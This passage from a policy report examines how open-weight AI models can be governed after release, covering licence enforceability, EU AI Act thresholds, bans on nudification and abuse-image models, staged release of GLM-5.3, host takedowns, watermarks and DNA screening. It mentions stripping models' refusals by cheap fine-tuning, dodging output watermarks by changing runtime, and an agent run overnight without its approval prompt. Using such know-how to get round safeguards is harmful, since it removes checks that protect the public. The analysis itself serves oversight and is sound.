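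Their explanation is that a Python package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, and those dependencies stay intact with their own licences. A fine-tuned model replaces its parent, and the parent's terms survive only if somebody writes them down again. The explanation is convincing, but the comparison isn't exact, because the GPL's strictness is different from a ban on harmful uses, and a package that merely depends on another may be free to choose its own licence.

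The researchers then simulated Hugging Face filling in missing licence information and measured how many steps it took for the auditable share to fall to 0.20 or below. Today it takes seven steps.

| Share of missing licences that the platform deals with | Models inherit their parents' strictest licence | Every model must declare a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
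| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |

Inheritance does little because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence. A compulsory declaration would also cover those models, which are assumed in the simulation to be restricted by default. Outsiders would then have a clear answer, but it would sometimes be wrong because some makers never wanted a restriction. Even a complete set of labels would only show deployers which terms apply, without making anybody follow them.

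### Neglect of even the easy duties

People who ignore a ban on certain uses may object to the ban, or may simply not bother with licences. A second audit suggests that not bothering explains much of this behaviour. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (February 2026) examined models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3 licence. These licences don't restrict how people use a model, and they require very little beyond keeping the licence text and copyright notice.

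Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% didn't include the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 16,408 applications in the same supply chains, 74.2% had both for their own code. Even when a model included both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. Large organisations were no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, including Google and Microsoft, seven met both requirements.

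If people so often skip a duty that doesn't burden them, a missing use restriction is weak evidence that anyone wanted to escape it. Developers would then also have little reason to expect stricter wording to reach the people who use their models several steps later.

### Whether weights have a copyright

A court case over a use restriction would probably begin with copyright, because copyright would apply to every deployer. Henderson and Lemley think the developer would probably lose the copyright claim. American copyright protects works by human authors. People choose a model's training data and training method, but an automated process sets its billions of weights. Copyright also doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation, and weights are largely a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

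A developer could reply that compiled software is just as unreadable, yet copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. The developer could try other arguments:

- It could claim copyright in its selection of training data. But it usually doesn't own the data, and taking whatever is available on the internet involves little creativity.
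- It could rely on its copyright in the software that runs the model. That copyright is probably valid, but the deployer can switch to a different runtime.
- It could argue that the model stores copies of works the developer owns. That would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for storing *their* works.

According to Chae and colleagues, there is no settled precedent, so a court could still rule that copyright protects model weights. If it ruled that copyright doesn't protect them, the licence would lose most of its force. A copyright licence works by threatening to withdraw a permission, which the deployer doesn't need if the law doesn't forbid copying the weights.

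### Whether the deployer agreed to anything

That leaves contract law. A person who clicked to accept Meta's terms has probably made a contract, since American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. But people often upload copies of models elsewhere without the terms, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley found a demo page for a Stable Diffusion image model that showed no terms, even though the model's developer ran the page.

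Federal copyright law can also override a contract. The rationale is that Congress left some things free for anyone to copy, and a company shouldn't be able to take that freedom away by posting terms on a website. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996, one federal appeals court held that a simple two-party contract is different from a copyright and therefore enforceable. In 2022, another ruled against Genius, a website that tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying song lyrics that Genius didn't own.

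Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive than bans on building a competing model. A ban on impersonating people, for example, concerns privacy and deception more than copying. Henderson and Lemley expect that some narrow, specific terms of this kind could survive, but that vague ones would be less likely to.

### What the developer could win, and from whom

Even a developer with a valid contract might gain little by suing. Because it gave the model away, it would struggle to quantify its losses from a breach. A court could order the deployer to stop, but the developer would first have to discover the breach, and it usually can't monitor a downloaded copy.

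The contract also doesn't bind people who get the model from someone else. Suppose a volunteer accepts the Llama terms, removes the model's refusals, and uploads the result under a permissive licence. The developer might have a claim against the volunteer, if it could identify them. But it would have no contract with the thousands of people who downloaded the altered copy, and without a copyright, no other obvious claim against them.

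Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks don't fill the gap. Under a 2021 US Supreme Court ruling, someone with lawful access to a computer system doesn't break the federal hacking law just by using that access in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to treat a deployer as a hacker for changing weights that the developer handed over in full. The Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting round a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, doesn't count as breaking a digital lock under copyright law.

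This analysis of American law comes from two scholars who openly dislike many of these terms, and they admit that some terms might be enforceable against a user who really agreed to them. But their argument doesn't depend on every part being right. If weights turned out to be protected by copyright, developers could sue people who never agreed to the licence, but would still have to find them.

### Enforcement so far

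As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They considered image generators a perfect test case, because nearly all the open ones have terms that would forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people were plainly making them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images. Some of the sites used altered open models, but the suit relied on California's business law rather than the models' licences.

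In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices asking websites to take down unofficial copies of its Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

The cost of a lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies have a conflict of interest, since many of them collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it. A ruling that such terms are enforceable could hurt these companies more than the misuse of a few models does, while the opposite ruling would show every deployer that the licence can't be enforced. The companies may therefore prefer to leave the terms untested in court.

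Courts have enforced ordinary software licences, where the copyright is secure. Jewitt and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaching the GPL.

### Why a firm might comply anyway

A company may obey a licence simply to avoid a court case, even if it doesn't expect to lose. Henderson and Lemley accept this point, and cite research which found that people feel bound by contracts even if a court wouldn't enforce them. Litigation costs can also force a defendant to close long before the final judgment, as happened to Ross Intelligence, a legal research company sued for copyright infringement over its training data.

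This is probably the best argument for use restrictions, and it should apply most strongly to firms with assets, customers and lawyers. But none of the audits measures how often such firms obey the restrictions. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since even Google and Microsoft mostly left out the paperwork that permissive licences require. That may be a poor guide to how they would treat a ban on weapons work, which their lawyers would surely take more seriously.

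A signed agreement is much stronger than terms on a download page. In a 2024 case about copying posts from the social network X, a federal judge refused to enforce X's terms of service but distinguished them from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties. So the hospital that employs the small firm could write the banned uses into its own contract. It would know whom to sue, could measure its losses, and wouldn't need to own a copyright.

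Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith research. Researchers have complained that such terms discourage them from testing released models, while scammers are unlikely to read the terms at all.

### Which deployers a licence binds

A licence binds a deployer that agreed to it, that somebody can find, and that has something to lose.

| Deployer | Agreed to the terms? | Could the developer find a breach? | What it risks |
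|---|---|---|---|
| Large company using an official copy | Yes | Fairly likely, through staff, customers or the press | A lawsuit and its reputation |
| The small firm using an official copy | Probably, with one click | Only if somebody complains | A dispute it can't afford, and its customers' trust |
| User of a relabelled copy | Probably not | Unlikely | Very little |
| Anonymous misuser | Perhaps, under a false name | Very unlikely | Almost nothing from the licence |

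Even the two companies can avoid a restriction without breaking it by choosing another model. Since 61.4% of the most popular models are under permissive licences, the small firm could probably find one that writes code about as well as its current model. The restriction binds the firm only while the restricted model is clearly better or switching is inconvenient.

The licence may also restrict the firm less than its lawyer fears. Most of the banned uses have nothing to do with writing software. If fine-tuning on the firm's coding style unintentionally weakened the model's refusals, that wouldn't break a term like Llama 3.2's, which covers only intentional removal of safety measures. Letting the agent work overnight without approval probably wouldn't break the model's licence either, because the approval prompt is part of a separate program.

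The licence does little to deter anonymous misusers. Fraud and sexual images of children are already crimes, and someone willing to risk prison won't be put off by losing permission to use a free model.

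## Laws, hosting platforms and outside services

Laws apply even to people who never accepted a licence, and they carry heavier penalties than losing permission to use a model. But the police can't see inside the small firm's server any better than a developer can. Some controls avoid that problem because they act before the weights reach the deployer, or when the deployer needs something from someone else.

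### When changing a model makes the firm its provider

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk". The provider of a model that poses such a risk must also assess it, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents.

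A deployer that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The legal question, as the law firm Freshfields explains, is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if

*c* > *C* / 3

where *c* is the computing used for the modification and *C* is the computing used to train the original. A deployer that can't estimate *C* uses 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other.

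To remove GLM-5.3's refusals, Anthropic used roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a thousandth of the first fallback threshold and a tenth of the second. A deployer could therefore remove the refusals from a leading model without becoming its provider, and the small firm's fine-tuning on its own code would fall even further below the thresholds.

The Commission's high threshold successfully spares ordinary customisers. But, like a chip rule based on computing power, it misses dangerous changes that need little computation. The guidance isn't binding, so the Commission could still argue that removing refusals raises systemic risk however little computation it takes, though nothing in the FAQ suggests that it plans to. Even above the threshold, a modifier only has to document its own changes.

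Keeping the model on its own server wouldn't necessarily exempt the firm, because the Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others. A hobbyist who runs a model at home isn't placing it on the market. The Commission would probably learn of an undeclared modification only from a published model, a customer or a former employee. It gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026, and doesn't seem to have fined anyone for modifying a model.

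### The ban on nudification systems

On December 2, 2026, a new ban under the AI Act took effect. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions, which treat providers and deployers differently:

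- A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.
- A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose.

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Both are usually part of the wrapper, which developers of open image models don't control. If courts decide that running a model without its filter isn't a significant technical modification, these developers will need to build safeguards into the weights, for example by training on data without sexual images.

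The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000.

Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (2026) reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make nudified images. That may overstate the ban's reach. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so making such images alone at home may be a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes, but it doesn't cover images that the maker never publishes. Private use mostly comes to light when a victim sees an image or when police search a device for another reason.

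Enforcement has started slowly even against public websites. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The other site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but these sites are far easier to find than a model on somebody's laptop.

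The Commission began with the companies that lead users to nudification apps. Stanciuc reports that it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how the apps reach people through their services. That seems sensible, since all four are large and easy to find, and they have much to lose in Europe.

### Models made to produce child abuse images

Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, but possessing a model built to produce them often wasn't, because a file of weights contains no picture and laws about pictures didn't clearly apply to it. Offenders exposed this gap by sharing versions of open image models adapted to produce such images, which ran offline where no company could notice. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory also reported finding more than a thousand verified abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers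 had used to train the Stable Diffusion models.

In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, make or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Police who seize a computer could then act on the model itself, without first proving what it had generated. The government later proposed an exception for authorised testers, because developers otherwise couldn't lawfully check whether their own models would produce abuse images.

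Prosecutors have brought cases over AI-generated abuse images. In 2024, the US government charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of them. Investigators found him through a report from Instagram, where he had allegedly sent some to a teenage boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of private possession on constitutional grounds but let the production and distribution charges proceed, and the government appealed. Also in February 2025, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a website that sold access to such images for a small online payment.

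A message exposed the first suspect, and the website needed customers. Neither case began with someone inspecting a model. Someone who makes images without showing them to anyone or paying anyone is very hard to catch, though where possession is an offence, a chance discovery is enough for a conviction.

### Liability for those who pass a model on

People who publish an altered model are easier to find than people who run one privately. But Tse and colleagues say it isn't settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release.

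In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from derivatives that others made cheaply. This would have given developers a strong reason to test how their models behave after tampering. Opponents argued that no developer can answer for everything strangers do with its work, and that the bill would end open releases.

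The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable for injuries as if it were the original manufacturer, even if it wasn't negligent. The small firm could face a claim if it sold a modified agent that injured someone. A volunteer who uploads an altered model for free would mostly be exempt, because the rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

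Under EU law, a website that hosts models generally isn't liable for an illegal upload until it knows about it, and then it has to act quickly. This gives hosts more reason to answer complaints than to look for problems themselves.

### The last point at which a developer can refuse

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can withhold them, so it doesn't need to detect or punish anybody. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, write that open-weight models have "no undo button", since deleting the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have. Tse and colleagues say that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.

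They therefore recommend sorting models into three zones before release:

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if somebody strips the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable with protective measures | Release in stages, or only to vetted users |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspend or postpone |

A developer who discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone can only ask others to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a hosted one.

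Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. At the launch on August 14, 2026, only selected security partners got access, in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered broader access through its own service. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28.

Z.ai had reason to be careful, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that this ability "developed faster than we expected". In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI works with Z.ai, so it isn't neutral, but the precedent is still useful.

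The delay gave defenders a two-week head start. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Software makers can hardly fix that many flaws in that time, let alone get customers to install the fixes. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model, and Anthropic's tests the following month confirmed this.

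A longer delay would have helped more, but the benefit would have been limited. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already public, and every improvement came from later training. Another well-equipped lab might therefore have achieved something similar from the public model. Özcan and colleagues make a related complaint that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

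Gated downloads are a compromise in which the developer sends weights only to people it has approved. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy publicly. One careless approved user is enough to defeat this control. Letting outsiders work with a model on the developer's own machines is much safer, because they never receive the weights.

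### What hosts and cloud companies can remove

After a model is released, the websites that host models can still refuse to carry it. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to these platforms because users no longer have to go through the developer to use the model.

Removing a model from a hosting site stops new downloads of that copy, but users can upload others. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, and volunteers soon put up a mirror on the same site. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

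Both episodes involved models with many fans. An obscure model might disappear after a host removes it, and even a popular one becomes harder for a casual user to find. But Hugging Face carries thousands of language models whose makers advertise that they removed the refusals, so it evidently doesn't delete models for that alone. This policy is defensible because many legitimate users want such models, but it means that moderation does little to restrict these models.

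Cloud companies can refuse service to people who need rented hardware. They know who pays the bill and how many GPUs the customer uses, but they don't normally read what a customer's model writes, and protected hardware can stop them from reading it. They are more likely to act on a complaint, such as a report of attacks from one of their addresses. They have the most leverage over large models, because few people have the hardware to run them at home. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, about the memory of three H100s. They have no such leverage over the small firm, which has its own server.

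### Fingerprints and watermarks

An investigator who finds a suspicious service may want to know which model it runs. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which model another was derived from, and for hiding a mark in a model's weights that survives some modification. In one version of the mark, the developer trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. If the investigator sends the service that prompt and gets the expected reply, that is strong evidence that the service runs the model or a derivative.

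This identifies the model but not the person running it, because everybody downloads the same file. A developer that approves each download could put a different mark in every copy and trace a leak to one recipient. Either way, the investigator must query the model or obtain its weights, and nobody outside the small firm can do that if the model runs on a private server.

Watermarks in the output don't require access to the model. In a common design for text, the runtime uses a secret key to choose half of the vocabulary before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from that half. Somebody with the key counts the favoured tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens and computes

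*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

Unmarked text should contain about as many favoured tokens as other tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, *z* is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance roughly once in 90,000 tries.

The runtime adds this watermark, so a deployer can avoid it by using a runtime that doesn't. Researchers are trying to train watermarks into the weights, but Tse and colleagues say that fine-tuning and other changes can remove those too. They still think tracing is useful because it makes anonymous misuse harder. The EU now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This should label much ordinary AI content, though a missing mark doesn't prove that a person made something.

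### Screening what the model can't supply

Many harmful projects need more than a model. A scammer needs accounts to contact victims and a way to receive their money, and someone trying to make a virus needs biological material. The companies that provide these things can check requests on their own machines. Those checks don't depend on which model the customer uses or whether its safeguards are intact.

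| Service | What it can check | What it can refuse | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, telephone and social media companies | Identity and sudden bulk activity | An account | Stolen accounts and abuse on a small scale |
| Payment companies | Who receives money, and complaints | A transfer or a merchant account | Harm that earns nothing |
| Network companies | Attack traffic and reports from victims | A connection | Traffic that looks ordinary |
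| DNA synthesis companies | The sequence and the customer | An order | Orders placed with companies that don't screen |

Payment companies can have a lot of power over hosting platforms, because a site that ignores its critics may still need to accept credit cards. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies.

Synthetic DNA is the clearest case of a physical bottleneck, because a language model can't supply the material, however well it explains a procedure. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and asks who the customer is and why they want it. The company can then refuse to ship.

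Screening of DNA orders is uneven. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped. Screening was voluntary in most countries at the time. Screeners also have to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that standard screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After the software's makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The update protected against designs from every model, open or closed. Tse and colleagues list mandatory sequence checks among the measures that make a society more resilient to AI.

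Screening works less well when people need little besides the model to do harm. A person with a photograph and a laptop can make a sexual image of a classmate without opening an account or buying anything, and a service can intervene only if the person shares it. Hacking is an intermediate case because the attacker needs a network connection, but the target can often do more than any other outside party to prevent it, by installing security updates.

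Service providers make mistakes too, and a wrongly frozen bank account can ruin a small business, so the business would want a quick way to appeal. Screening also needs rules about which customers a company may refuse, or it could be used to punish unpopular ones.

### Banning dangerous weights or preparing for them

Some people want governments to forbid the release of the most dangerous models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless models that fail are kept off the market. He notes that the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models.

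Most people get weights from a few platforms and run large models on a few clouds, all of which a US ban could reach. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies would avoid it, and casual misusers would have more trouble finding it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng making the usual objection, that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images despite imperfect enforcement.

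This case is stronger because nobody can correct the mistake of permitting a dangerous model, whereas if a government wrongly delays a safe one, the public loses only some months of use. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because models' abilities are growing quickly and a developer may learn that a model has dangerous abilities only after people have misused it.

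Defenders of openness answer that delay also harms people. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in when hosted models refused to help, and a hospital under attack may need one just as urgently. Researchers also use open weights to find faults that a developer missed or kept quiet about. A power to ban models could leave a few companies and governments in control of the most capable AI, which would itself be dangerous.

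They also question how much harm a ban would prevent. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of tools people already have, which is small if a comparable model is already public. After GLM-5.3's launch, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with open models, warned that open models with such cybersecurity skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that early tests of other open-weight models suggest the threat may be smaller than such warnings imply.

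They propose building resilience. Money spent on fixing software, screening DNA and detecting fraud protects against open models, hosted models, stolen weights and people who use no AI at all. A ban covers only the models a regulator has identified in time, and the regulator has to repeat the work for every new one.

MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful even when enforcement is imperfect, but his comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because anyone can copy a model file, whereas a smuggler has to move every gun. The best time to enforce a restriction is before publication, when there is only one developer to deal with. After publication, a ban can make a model less convenient, but it can't make copies scarce.

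A restriction in one country is also effective only until a developer elsewhere publishes a similar model. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a Chinese ban alone might have gained roughly that much time. MacCarthy accepts this limit and wants the US and China to cooperate on a narrow set of dangers, with access to the American market as an incentive. The two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September.

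Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on the danger. For hacking, a staged release lets defenders use the model to repair software first, but withholding the model for long would hurt them too. The case for restriction is stronger for biological weapons, because vaccines and better screening take years and few legitimate users need that knowledge from a general model. A government that restricted such a model would still need better screening, because someone could steal the weights.
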